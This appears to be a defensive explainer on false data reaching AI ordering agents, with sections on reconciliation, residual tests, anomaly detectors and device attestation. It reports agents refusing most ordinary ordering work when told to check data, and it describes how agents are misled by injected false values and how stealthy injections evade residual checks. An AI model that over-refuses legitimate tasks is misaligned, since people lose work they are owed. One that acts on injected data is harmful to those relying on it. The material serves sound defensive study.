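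When told to check the count, the agents gave very few wrong answers, but they also gave correct counts for only about a fifth of the sound data. They seem to have refused most of the time. An ordering agent that behaved this way would buy no milk on most evenings, and the shop would run out even without an attack. Software that withheld the suspect count, instead of leaving the decision to the model, left at most 1.4% wrong and avoided this problem.

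OpenAI has since released GPT-6. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) covers GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 in simulated high-stakes jobs and mentions an improvement in GPT-6. The attacks in that paper unfold over many steps, so the improvement may not extend to a single false value. The strongest models may well use conflicting evidence better than the models in most of these studies, but they would still need such evidence to notice that a value is false.

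### What carries over to operational devices

Models probably tend to accept plausible values in operational data too, because a stock count reaches them as text returned by a tool, just as a search result does. They probably also respond better when errors are visible. Both points are inferences, as is most of what follows.

The biggest difference is that an agent can recompute a sum, reread a table or recall who Laika was, but it cannot look inside a fuel tank, and training cannot teach it how much fuel a particular station has tonight. The rate at which false data replace a model's own correct answers therefore has no real counterpart for tank levels, because the model has no correct answer of its own to replace.

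One of Yang and colleagues' additional tests comes closer to this situation. Agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that they could not read, relying on reports from another model that had read them. With true reports, they answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, they chose the wrong answer it supported in 94.7% of cases. An agent that learns a tank's level only from the gauge depends on its source in much the same way, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to do better without other information.

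An ordering agent often has other information, such as yesterday's level and today's sales. If a tank held 6,000 gallons last night, the station sold 2,000 and no delivery came, a reading of 8,000 should look wrong. It is unknown whether agents make this comparison unprompted. The label tests suggest that they may not give the mismatch enough weight even when someone points it out.

Agents may also make the opposite error and ignore correct sensor data. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested models on correct sensor readings that conflicted with what a user said. The models tended to follow the user, and numerical readings had almost no influence on their decisions. The researchers attribute this to the format of the data, not to a judgment that the sensors were unreliable. An agent could thus accept a false stock count from a database tool but ignore a correct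 temperature reading from a cold store because an employee insists that the room is fine.

The consequences of an error also differ. In these tests, a false answer ended up in a researcher's spreadsheet, whereas a real order, dispatch or repair may be hard to reverse. A refusal can also be expensive, since a shop with no delivery loses sales even if the agent was right to be suspicious. Researchers could easily run a more direct test by giving an ordering agent a false tank level and sales records that contradict it, then counting how many orders change. None of these studies includes such a test.

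## Can checks on the data catch a false reading?

A check can catch a false reading if it compares the reading with something the intruder did not also change. Counting the stock on a shelf exposes recorded sales that never took place, and two correct sensors expose a third that gives a false reading. Comparing records will not reveal a change if the intruder has altered all of them to agree. Small false changes can also go unnoticed among the ordinary ups and downs of sales or sensor readings, unless the check cancels those out.

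Ordinary software can run these checks before the data reach the agent, so they do not depend on the agent's own skepticism.

### Four extra sales a day

The false milk sales came as one large jump. A patient intruder could add a few sales a day instead.

Suppose a shop sells 40 bottles of shampoo a day on average. An agent reviews the stock daily and deliveries take six days, so each order has to cover seven days of sales. The shop also keeps a safety stock of 60 bottles. The agent orders enough to bring stock on hand plus stock on order up to 7 × 40 + 60 = 340 bottles.

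A compromised till now records four extra sales a day. Once the forecast reflects them, the agent expects 44 sales a day, and the target rises once, by 28 bottles, to 7 × 44 + 60 = 368. The false sales do more damage through the stock record, because each one removes a bottle that is still on the shelf, and the agent buys a replacement. After 30 days the stock record is 4 × 30 = 120 bottles too low. The agent's records show 368 bottles on hand and on order, but the true figure is 488.

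The surplus keeps growing by four bottles a day, but the false reading becomes detectable in the sales figures very slowly. Suppose daily sales have a standard deviation of 12, so that on about two days in three the shop sells between 28 and 52 bottles. An average over *n* days has a standard error of 12/√*n*. If the shop's software raises an alarm when the average moves by three standard errors, a shift of four bottles triggers it when 4 = 3 × 12/√*n*, which gives *n* = 81 days.

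| Days since the false sales began | Shift in average sales, in standard errors | Bottles missing from the books | True stock on hand and on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 40 | 408 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 120 | 488 |
| 81 | 3.0 | 324 | 692 |

For simplicity, the last column assumes that the forecast has fully adjusted by day 10.

The wait could be longer than 81 days, because on day 81 chance would still keep the measured average below the alarm line about half the time. The 81-day figure also depends on the shop knowing that its true average is 40. If it has to estimate that average from an earlier period of the same length, the wait doubles to 162 days. Even then, an alarm would show only that recorded sales had risen, which also happens when customers buy more shampoo.

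### Why a count works so much faster

Reconciliation means comparing independent records that must agree, such as recorded stock and a physical count. If nothing else goes wrong, two equations describe the shampoo:

- recorded stock = opening stock + deliveries − recorded sales
- actual stock = opening stock + deliveries − actual sales

Subtracting the first from the second leaves recorded sales minus actual sales, which is 120 bottles on day 30. The opening stock, the deliveries and the variation in demand cancel out, so the count is 120 bottles higher than the stock calculated from the records whether customers bought 1,100 bottles that month or 1,300.

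Ordinary errors in stock records can still hide the false sales at first. If counts of this product usually come within 20 bottles of the record, the false sales exceed that margin on the sixth day. The direction of the error also helps identify them, because theft and breakage leave fewer bottles than the record shows, while false sales leave more. A surplus can still have an innocent cause, such as a delivery that nobody scanned or a cashier who scanned the wrong variety. Comparing the till's sales with the money received can help distinguish false sales from these causes, because nobody paid for the 120 bottles.

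Entering the count corrects the stock record, and the agent then orders nothing for about three days while customers buy the excess. But entering the count doesn't correct the sales history, so the agent still forecasts 44 sales a day. To fix the forecast, staff can calculate the month's actual sales by adding deliveries to the opening stock and subtracting the counted stock.

A till that hides sales would do harm sooner. If it hid four sales a day, the target would fall to 7 × 36 + 60 = 312 bottles, and the books would overstate the stock by a further four bottles each day. The safety stock would be gone in eight to 15 days, depending on how fast the forecast adjusted, and the shop would start to run out of bottles.

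Counting takes staff time, so a shop cannot count every product every day. And if staff count with a compromised scanner, the scanner can report 120 fewer bottles than are on the shelf, so that the count matches the stock records.

### What a residual test measures

Electricity grids automate this kind of comparison. A control center receives readings from many meters and estimates the state of the grid from them, and the readings overlap enough to contradict each other if one is wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard test with a linear model:

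z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of true quantities, z is the list of readings, and e is the list of small measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each quantity on each reading. The software looks for the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W holds the weights. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the actual readings minus the readings the estimate predicts. The software combines the residuals into one number, in effect by adding their squares, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

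The simplest case is a tank with three equally accurate gauges. Each measures the same level, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Suppose the true level is 100 and measurement errors are negligible, but an intruder makes one or more gauges report 130.

| False gauges | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 130, 100, 100 | 110 | +20, −10, −10 | 600 |
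| Two | 130, 130, 100 | 120 | +10, +10, −20 | 600 |
| Three | 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When one gauge is false, it has the largest residual. When two are false, the alarm is just as strong, but the correct gauge has the largest residual. Software that discards the reading with the largest residual, an old method in power grids, would then discard the only true one. When all three are false, the residuals are zero and no alarm sounds, although the estimate is 30 too high.

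### Falsehoods that leave no residual

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result that Liu and colleagues proved. Suppose an intruder adds a list of falsehoods, a, to the readings, and that a = Hc for some list of errors c. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels itself out. The new residual is then

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

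The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is the same as before. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the false data adds nothing to the residual. The falsified readings are the ones the meters would have sent if the true state had been x + c, so they describe a possible state of the grid.

The same equations apply to the shampoo, because the till and the stock count both measure sales. After 30 days of average demand, the till shows 1,320 sales and the count implies 1,200, a residual of 120. If the intruder also lowers the count by 120, both give 1,320 and the residual disappears, as it does with three false gauges.

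In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, the falsifier usually needed to control only ten to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. Liu and colleagues noted that the falsifier also has to know H, which depends on the layout of the grid and is not easy to obtain. That requirement is less reassuring now, because Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extended the result to the nonlinear equations that describe a grid more accurately and found that the limit on detection does not depend on detailed knowledge of the particular system. A residual test measures how far the data are from something physically possible, so it accepts any false data that stay close enough. They conclude that grids need other defenses alongside consistency tests.

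Defenders can use the same algebra to decide which sensors to protect first. If the intruder cannot alter certain sensors, the falsehood a must be zero at each of them. If those sensors alone determine x, the only c that leaves them all unchanged is zero, so any falsehood large enough to stand out from measurement noise will leave a residual. In the tank, one protected gauge is enough. A worker's dipstick measurement or handwritten reading can serve the same purpose, as long as the intruder can't edit the record.

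### How many sensors make a majority

A protected sensor settles an argument only if the software knows which sensor it is. Otherwise the software has to rely on numbers.

Suppose *p* sensors measure the same thing and *f* of them are false. In the worst case, all the false ones report the same wrong value, and the correct sensors outnumber them only if *p* is at least 2*f* + 1. Tolerating one false sensor therefore requires three in total, and tolerating two requires five. With four sensors, two reading 100 and two reading 130, the data would look the same whichever pair was false, so no rule could identify the false pair. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the same limit for changing systems, where no method is guaranteed to recover the true state once half or more of the sensors are false.

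Detecting a problem takes fewer sensors. If at most *f* sensors are false, *f* + 1 are enough, because at least one is correct and its reading will differ from the false ones. The difference doesn't show which reading to believe.

Most sites do not have five identical sensors, but different sensors can substitute for one another. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the general condition for withstanding *k* false sensors, which is that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2*k* are removed. Suppose that two states could each explain the data if at most *k* sensors were false. Removing the sensors that would be false in either case removes at most 2*k*, and the rest agree with both states. If the remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same.

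The majority rule covers the worst case, but not every attack is the worst case. If two correct gauges read 100 and three false ones read 90, 130 and 145, the correct ones are a minority but also the only two that agree. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the true state with half or more of the sensors corrupted, provided certain conditions hold. Such methods are useful against clumsy or uncoordinated falsehoods, but less useful against someone who controls all the false gauges and can make them match.

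Shared equipment can also defeat the 2*f* + 1 rule, which counts false sensors, because an intruder may not need to compromise them one at a time. If five gauges send their readings through one gateway, whoever controls the gateway can change all five. If three of the five take updates from the same server, a single malicious update creates a false majority.

Suppose each of three gauges has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The chance that two or more are false at once is about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03%. If all three are behind a gateway that also has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of a false majority rises to just over 1%, about 34 times higher. Adding two more gauges behind the same gateway would hardly change that figure.

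A check should therefore be judged by how many separate components an intruder would have to control to defeat it. Devices from different brands may not count as separate, because they can share a design, as truck logging devices do. A fuel station could check the tank gauge against delivery records and pump sales, which come from different equipment. But if one back-office computer collects all of these records before the agent sees them, the comparison should take place before the data reach that computer, or use a paper delivery receipt.

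### Detectors that learn what is normal

The residual test needs a model of how the readings depend on each other. When researchers can't write one by hand, they train software on past data and treat readings far from its predictions as suspicious. Much of this work uses recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research.

Checks on the data can do very well in tests, but as with the blocked tool calls, false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) describes a small neural network that caught 13,387 of 13,495 abnormal sequences in SWaT data and raised 342 false alarms on 16,496 normal ones. Almost half of those test sequences were abnormal. If only one in 1,000 were abnormal, the same error rates would make about 95% of the alarms false.

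A detector's false alarm rate may not stay the same over time. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) scored the residuals of five existing detectors with one common measure and set the alarm level so that about 1% of moments in the earlier, normal training data would exceed it. For four of the detectors, between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal moments in the later SWaT recording exceeded that level. The normal data had shifted between the two recordings, for reasons the researchers did not identify.

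The exception was GeCo, at 1.3%. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues built GeCo, presented in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, to derive models of normal behavior from past process data in a form that plant staff can read. It performed about as well as rules written by experts. In Shi and colleagues' tests on data from a second testbed, a water distribution network called WADI, GeCo separated attacks from normal operation only weakly.

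One remedy is to keep updating the definition of normal, which Shi and colleagues tried using the preceding 12 hours of data. They measured the chance that a random moment during an attack scores higher than a random normal moment, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Updating raised this chance by 0.20 to 0.34 for three detectors on WADI. But one attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, long enough for the updates to count part of it as normal, and GeCo's score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518.

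The average over all 15 combinations of detector and testbed was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with constant updates. It rose to 0.809 with updates only where a preliminary check found that the old definition no longer fitted. That check used the complete recording, which an operator does not have during an attack. It also worked poorly on a set of chemical batch processes, where it recommended updates for 17 recordings but they helped in only five.

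The shampoo forecast has the same weakness. Once it has adjusted to 44 sales a day, the false sales no longer look unusual.

An intruder may also have entered the system before the detector's training began. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added some attack records to supposedly normal SWaT data and trained 11 detectors on the mixture. They scored the detectors by F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

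| Detector | Judges a record by | F1, clean training data | F1, with 1% attack records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | How well a neural network can reproduce a short sequence | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| LOF | How isolated it is compared with its nearest neighbors | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| ABOD | The angles between it and its neighbors | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| KNN | Its distance to a nearby training record | 0.848 | 0.335 |

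A detector that compares a record with its neighbors fails when some of the neighbors are attacks. Four other detectors, which summarize the data more broadly, lost at most 0.068 even when the researchers added 10%. But even after clean training, those four missed 29% to 42% of attack records, compared with 14% for LOF. Ozbek and colleagues used a single dataset and did not optimize the added records for maximum damage, so a skilled intruder might do more. A company that trains a detector on its till data should first reconcile those data with counts and payments.

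Small falsehoods remain a problem even with clean training data. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each reading with the value expected from the last few readings, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. They prove limits on both false alarms and missed attacks, which few such methods offer. The limit on false alarms applies when the two previous readings were true. The limit on missed attacks applies only to falsehoods above a minimum size, so such a guarantee would not cover something like four extra sales a day in a shop whose sales vary by 12. They leave smaller, stealthy falsehoods to later work. A longer window of past readings is not a simple fix, because they expect it to make the test slower to react.

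### Carrying on with a false sensor

After an alarm, a robot still needs its correct position, and an agent still needs the right order quantity. Some recent work is therefore aimed at keeping a system running after detection.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) simulates a cart that balances a pole and has a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. The program controlling the cart starts with a map of which sensors contribute to which estimates. For example, the camera and the wheel sensor both contribute to the estimate of the cart's position, so an alarm about position could mean that either is compromised. The program keeps a probability that each sensor is compromised and updates it whether or not an alarm goes off. When that probability gets too high, the program switches the sensor off and recalculates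 recent estimates without it.

When the program can't determine which explanation of the readings is correct, it can push the cart in a way that would produce different readings under each one. The best version did this when the probability that a sensor was compromised was between 50% and 59%. When an attack on the wheel sensor ended but one on the motion sensor continued, these pushes helped the program determine sooner that the wheel sensor was no longer compromised.

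The researchers ran each attack 50 times. In the shortest, which lasted half a second, some of the five comparison methods kept the pole upright. In the longer attacks, all five let it fall every time, while the new program failed significantly less often. One of the five ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions, which drifted further from the truth as the attack went on. The new program needs at least some sensors to be correct at any given moment, and Andersson and Dán assume that the intruder cannot alter the detection software or the commands to the cart.

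They justify the pushes with a simpler problem, a choice between a cheap, rough test and an expensive, accurate one. The expensive test is worth paying for when the probability of an attack is in a middle range, where the result could change the decision. Suppose a shop's expensive test is a physical count that is always right, and that wrongly trusting or distrusting a till costs ten times as much as counting. With no other new evidence, the manager should order a count whenever the probability that the till is compromised is between 10% and 90%. Below 10%, trusting the till has a lower expected cost than counting. Above 90%, the manager should stop using the till's data without ordering a count.

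Another approach replaces the suspect reading with a forecast. Lari (2025), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals*, simulated four mobile robots that keep a formation by sharing their positions. Software forecasts each position from the last 60 readings, treats any difference between the reading and the forecast as false data, and subtracts it. To save computing time, a classifier first sorts the signal by complexity, which determines the forecasting model used. The classifier was correct in 96.68% of test cases. The selected models had typical errors of 0.17 to 0.36 meters and took about 5 to 10 milliseconds per forecast.

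Subtracting that difference from the reading leaves exactly the forecast, so the robot steers by prediction while the correction is active. Steering by prediction failed in the longer cart simulations, although Lari's forecasting models are different. The method also cannot distinguish a false position reading from a real but unexpected movement. If a forklift pushed the robot two meters sideways, the software would subtract the two meters, and the robot would continue as if it had not been pushed.

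A system can also be designed to depend less on any one sensor. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a way to rearrange a controller's calculations so that the controller relies more on redundant sensors and less on an attacked one. In its simulated example with four sensors, falsifying either of two sensors did significant damage, while falsifying either of the others did much less. A company that can afford to secure only some of its devices could use a similar comparison to decide which to secure first.

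## How can a device prove what it is and what it runs?

A device can prove its identity by signing a fresh random number with a secret key that never leaves it. To prove what software it started, it can send a record signed by a protected chip to a separate computer, which compares the record with a list of approved software. These proofs expose impostors and many altered devices. They work less well against an intruder who takes over approved software while it is running, and they cannot help when an uncompromised device receives false input.

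Suppose a warehouse has a handheld scanner, number 417, that sends stock counts to a server, and an AI agent orders goods based on those counts.

### Device identity

The scanner signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The safest place for the private key is a separate security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), which generates both keys itself and never releases the private one. Malicious software on the scanner could still have the chip sign false messages, but it could not copy the private key to another device.

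A certificate links the public key to the scanner's serial number and carries the maker's signature. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, December 2024) explains how routers and similar equipment can use such certificates. The same method would work for a scanner. The server sends a random number, and the scanner signs it and sends it back. The server checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, then checks that the maker signed the certificate. A recording of an earlier answer fails because the number is new each time.

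The maker's certificate shows that 417 is a genuine scanner, but a thief could buy the same model. The company therefore has to enroll its own scanners, either by listing their serial numbers or by installing a second key and certificate that it controls. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general design for attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023, makes the same point about laptops. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer.

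If a scanner goes missing, the company revokes its certificate by adding it to a list of certificates that are no longer valid. This works only if the stock server checks the list. A thief could also move the TPM from a real scanner into a counterfeit one, which might be impossible to tell from the original. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore recommend some physical protection for the device.

If the stock server checks signatures, device identity would stop an intruder on the message broker from passing off invented counts as scanner 417's. But it doesn't show whether the scanner itself has been tampered with, because the scanner keeps the same key after a break-in and can sign false counts with it.

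### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops unapproved software from running while a device starts. On PCs, and on the many tills built like PCs, the startup software checks programs against an allow list and a deny list, as NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains. It runs a program only if it matches the allow list and not the deny list. The allow list consists mainly of certificates, so a program usually counts as approved if the holder of a listed certificate has signed it.

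A remote server cannot easily tell whether secure boot is working on a device, because an intruder who controls the device can falsify what it reports. For example, the BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. Affected PCs showed secure boot as active and enforcing when it no longer protected the later stages of startup.

Measured boot records what starts, without blocking anything. Before one program starts the next, it computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. It sends this measurement to the TPM, which updates a register:

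new = hash(old, measurement)

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the scanner loads a bootloader, an operating system and a stock program, with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register then takes three values in turn:

- r₁ = hash(0, m₁)
- r₂ = hash(r₁, m₂)
- r₃ = hash(r₂, m₃)

If an intruder has replaced the operating system, the replacement's measurement is different, so the second value becomes some other number, s₂. The false system cannot prevent this, because the bootloader measured it before starting it. To hide the change, it would have to find a measurement x for which hash(s₂, x) = r₃, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a strong hash function. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement because the calculation is one-way. Restarting the scanner resets the register, but also starts the measurements again.

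Nothing measures the program that makes the first measurement, so the maker has to protect it, for example by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite. The hash function also has to be secure. Researchers have produced different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash, and the older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0.

The final register value shows that something changed but not what, so the device also keeps a log of the individual measurements. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* gives an example log from a Linux PC with 136 measured entries, spread over several registers. The log can be stored in ordinary memory, because anyone can repeat the hash calculation from its entries and compare the result with the registers.

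A company can use both methods together, but NSA warns that administrators sometimes wrongly assume that a TPM or attestation turns secure boot on. One TPM register records the secure boot settings, so a server that receives the register values can check those settings.

### One exchange with a warehouse scanner

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation into roles, which one organization or several can fill.

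| Role | In the warehouse | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Scanner 417 | Evidence about its software |
| Endorser | The scanner's maker | A signed statement that the scanner's security chip is genuine |
| Reference value provider | Usually the maker again | Measurements of known software |
| Verifier | A security server | A judgment of the evidence |
| Relying party | The stock server | The decision to accept or refuse counts |

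Suppose the maker has published measurements for versions 8.1 and 8.2 of the scanner's software. Version 8.1 has a known flaw, so the company allows only 8.2. The exchange could go as follows:

1. At 6:00 a worker switches on the scanner. It connects to the verifier and proves its identity, and the verifier sends it a new random number.
2. The TPM signs the random number together with the register values. This signed statement is called a quote. The scanner sends back the quote and the log.
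3. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then recalculates the register values from the log, which would expose a missing or altered entry.
4. The verifier compares the measurements in the log with the reference values. They match version 8.1, so the software is genuine.
5. The company's policy requires 8.2, so the verifier rejects the scanner anyway. The worker installs the update and restarts it.
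6. At 6:10 the scanner answers a new random number, and its measurements match 8.2. The verifier signs a result saying that scanner 417 passed and that the result expires at 6:40.
7. The stock server checks the verifier's signature, the expiry time and the identity of the connected scanner. It then applies its own rules, such as which warehouse 417 may send counts for.

In this version, the scanner carries the result to the stock server. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to showing a passport. In the alternative, which they compare to an employer's background check, the scanner gives its evidence to the stock server, which forwards it to the verifier. The verifier must then be available whenever the stock server needs a judgment. In the passport version, the stock server can keep using a result while the verifier is down, but only until the result expires.

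The scanner should have separate keys for identity and attestation. The identity key must sign any random number a server sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a forged quote. The attestation key signs only quotes that the TPM itself produces.

A compromised scanner, 417, could forward the verifier's random number to a clean one, 418, and return 418's quote as its own. The quote would be fresh and correctly signed, and it would show no malware. To catch this, the verifier compares the serial number in the connection's certificate, 417, with the one in the attestation key's certificate, 418.

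### The Entity Attestation Token

Makers describe their devices in different ways, which is awkward for a stock server that deals with tills, scanners and trackers. In April 2025 the IETF published a common format as a proposed standard. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a signed message of claims about a device. The message can carry a device's evidence or a verifier's result. The simplest example in the paper contains a random number, a permanent device number, the maker's number, and the name and version of the software.

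Other claims could help the stock server judge scanner 417:

- One states whether the scanner started with software that its maker authorized.
- Another gives the state of its debugging functions, which technicians use to inspect or change running software. There are five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently".
- The time since the last restart and the total number of restarts could reveal that someone restarted the scanner in the middle of a shift.

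A valid token may still be weak evidence, because the standard makes none of these claims compulsory and sets no minimum level of security for the device. Some devices will protect the signing key in a TPM, while others will rely on ordinary software, which an intruder might control. The verifier therefore has to know how each device model protects its key before it can decide how far to trust a token.

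### When the intruder arrives after startup

Suppose scanner 417 starts with approved software at 6:10 and an intruder takes it over at 10:00. If the verifier sends a new random number at 10:05, the scanner may well pass, because the TPM's new signature covers register values that describe the software the scanner started almost four hours earlier.

Some operating systems also measure each program they launch later, so a new malicious program would appear in the log. But an intruder can avoid launching a new program by changing a running one in memory or misusing an approved one. In the BadBarcode demonstration, for example, the boarding pass opened an ordinary command window. Repeating the check more often helps only if the change would affect a measurement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can always change just after it produces its evidence. Fedorkow and colleagues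 leave continuous attestation of running software to other researchers.

One method is control-flow attestation, which checks the order in which a program runs its instructions. Many attacks make a program run its own instructions in a forbidden order, without injecting new code. Protected software or hardware on the device records the program's jumps from one block of instructions to another, and a verifier compares them with the permitted jumps, which engineers can work out in advance.

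*HPCCFA* (2026) distinguishes attestation from control-flow integrity, which blocks certain attacks as they happen. Blocking an attack can crash the program, which is dangerous if the program is flying a drone. With attestation, other drones can learn of the attack and stop cooperating with the compromised one.

An intruder who controls the device may refuse to send the record. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes designs that deal with this by pausing the device's application until the verifier confirms that it has received and accepted the record. This is a serious drawback for a shop, because a till built this way could stop processing sales whenever it lost its connection to the verifier.

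Recording jumps also slows a program down, and many designs that reduce the delay need custom hardware. *RunPBA* (2025) instead uses features of off-the-shelf processors for small devices. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) adds a record of jumps in running applications to the measurements made at startup. Its tests include a Python interpreter, which makes many of the jumps that need recording, and numerical programs, which make few. The slowdown on a scanner would therefore depend on its software as well as its processor. According to *ASAP* (2022), even a dedicated chip for ordinary attestation is too expensive for the smallest sensors.

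### Flawed software, stolen keys and false verifiers

Attestation shows that a device started approved software, but approved software can have flaws. BootHole was a flaw in GRUB, a widely used bootloader for Linux. Vendors had signed GRUB, so secure boot accepted it, but an attacker could use a malformed settings file to run other code. Vendors released corrected versions and put the old ones on the deny list, but some older devices did not have enough memory for all the entries. A verifier can avoid this memory limit by keeping its list of rejected versions on a server. It would then reject every scanner that still ran an old version, including the many that nobody had attacked.

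The approved software could also be malicious from the start. In TrapX's account of Zombie Zero, the scanner manufacturer's website offered infected software. If that manufacturer had also supplied the reference values, the infected software would have matched them. Fedorkow and colleagues advise checking closely how suppliers create these values, and warn that insider attacks on software are particularly hard to spot.

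Some makers may not publish reference values. A common IETF format for them was still a draft in March 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. If so, the company could measure a new scanner itself and use the results as its reference values. This would reveal later changes, but any malware already on that scanner would be approved along with its other software.

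Device checks can also fail when private keys leak. In the PKFail case, vendors shipped devices with test certificates that they should have replaced. Some of the matching private keys had become public, so attackers could use them to bypass secure boot. Similarly, anyone who copies a scanner's attestation key at the factory can forge the scanner's evidence. If the chip generates its own key, the factory doesn't have to copy one in, but the maker must still ensure that it certifies only genuine keys.

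The verifier is an even better target, because an intruder who controls it can approve every compromised scanner, or reject every sound one and stop work in the warehouse. Someone who can edit its reference values or policy has much the same power. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the stock server could require the verifier to pass attestation first. That helps, but the stock server must then judge the verifier's evidence, so it needs trustworthy reference values of its own. I think the arrangement is still worthwhile, because a company can guard one server much better than a thousand scanners that workers carry.

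### Signed readings

The exchange above covers the scanner but not its individual counts. The scanner can also sign each count together with the product, location, time and a sequence number. Changing a count later on the gateway or broker then invalidates the signature, and the sequence numbers reveal missing or repeated messages. If the gateway converts counts to another format, it has to pass on the original signed message too, and the stock database should keep that message with its running total.

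Where a device signs its data matters, because a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. Shen and colleagues defeated the signatures on a robot arm by changing the data before the security software signed it. *IoT Notary* (2021) describes a controller that seals sensor readings inside a protected part of its processor, so that others can later check that nobody has altered the log. The design protects readings only after they reach the controller, and it assumes that the sensors are tamper-proof and that no other device can impersonate them.

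### Attesting the code that produced a value

Even a signature from a protected chip does not show how the device calculated the value it signs. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) attaches evidence about the calculation to the result. In its example, drones flying in formation exchange their positions from satellite navigation to avoid collisions.

When one drone requests another's position, it sends a random number. The second drone discards any stored positions and calculates a new one. One monitor tracks which parts of the second drone's software handle the position, and another records the jumps those parts make. The second drone signs the position and the record together. The first drone then checks that every jump was possible in the approved software. It also checks how often the jumps repeat, since an unusual number of repetitions can also indicate an attack.

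Abera and colleagues reduced the overhead in two ways. They checked only the parts of the software that handled the requested value, which for a position was one of the 13 running parts. They also counted how often each jump occurred instead of listing the jumps in order. The position calculation made 22,249 jumps, so a full list at 8 bytes per jump would take about 178 kilobytes. Only 173 of the jumps were distinct, so a table with 16 bytes for each needed 2.8 kilobytes.

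| Measured on a drone's flight controller | Position software only | All 13 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps recorded | 22,249 | 1,005,120 |
| Time to produce the evidence | 0.84 seconds | 39.8 seconds |
| Time to check it | 0.85 seconds | 39.9 seconds |

Most of the time DIAT takes goes into updating a hash for each jump. Each update takes 37 microseconds, so 22,249 jumps take 0.82 seconds. In simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices, DIAT added about 400% to the running time in two of three arrangements, compared with signing the messages alone.

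A stock count can wait two seconds for these checks, but a drone flying at 10 meters per second would travel about 17 meters while it produced the evidence and another drone checked it. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) therefore requires that the evidence be recent, that the check pass, and that it finish before a physical deadline. Abera and colleagues expect special hardware to speed up the recording. But their test processor lacked the hardware that DIAT needs to keep the parts of the software separate, so the measured times do not include the time this separation would add.

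The savings also depend on which value is being checked. Position was an extreme case because only one part of the software handled it. Battery status involved 12 of the 13 running parts, which accounted for 98% of the recorded jumps, so checking only the relevant parts would have saved almost nothing.

DIAT cannot detect an attack that changes a number without changing the program's path. Suppose a scanner's software multiplies the number of cases by 12 bottles per case. If an intruder changes the 12 to 24, the program follows the same path but doubles the count. In 2019, Abera and colleagues knew of no general way to detect such attacks.

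Later work builds on this approach. The system in *GrandDetAuto* (2019), which finds malicious members of a large network, uses DIAT to check the positions that vehicles exchange. DIALED, a 2021 design cited in *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022), brings data integrity attestation to low-end devices.

### A sound device with a false input

Suppose someone sticks the barcode for power adapters on 40 boxes of cable. Scanner 417 has a valid certificate, approved software and a record of every jump its program made, with nothing unexpected in it. It reads the barcodes correctly and signs a count of 40 adapters. Based on that count, the agent orders no adapters, although the warehouse has run out.

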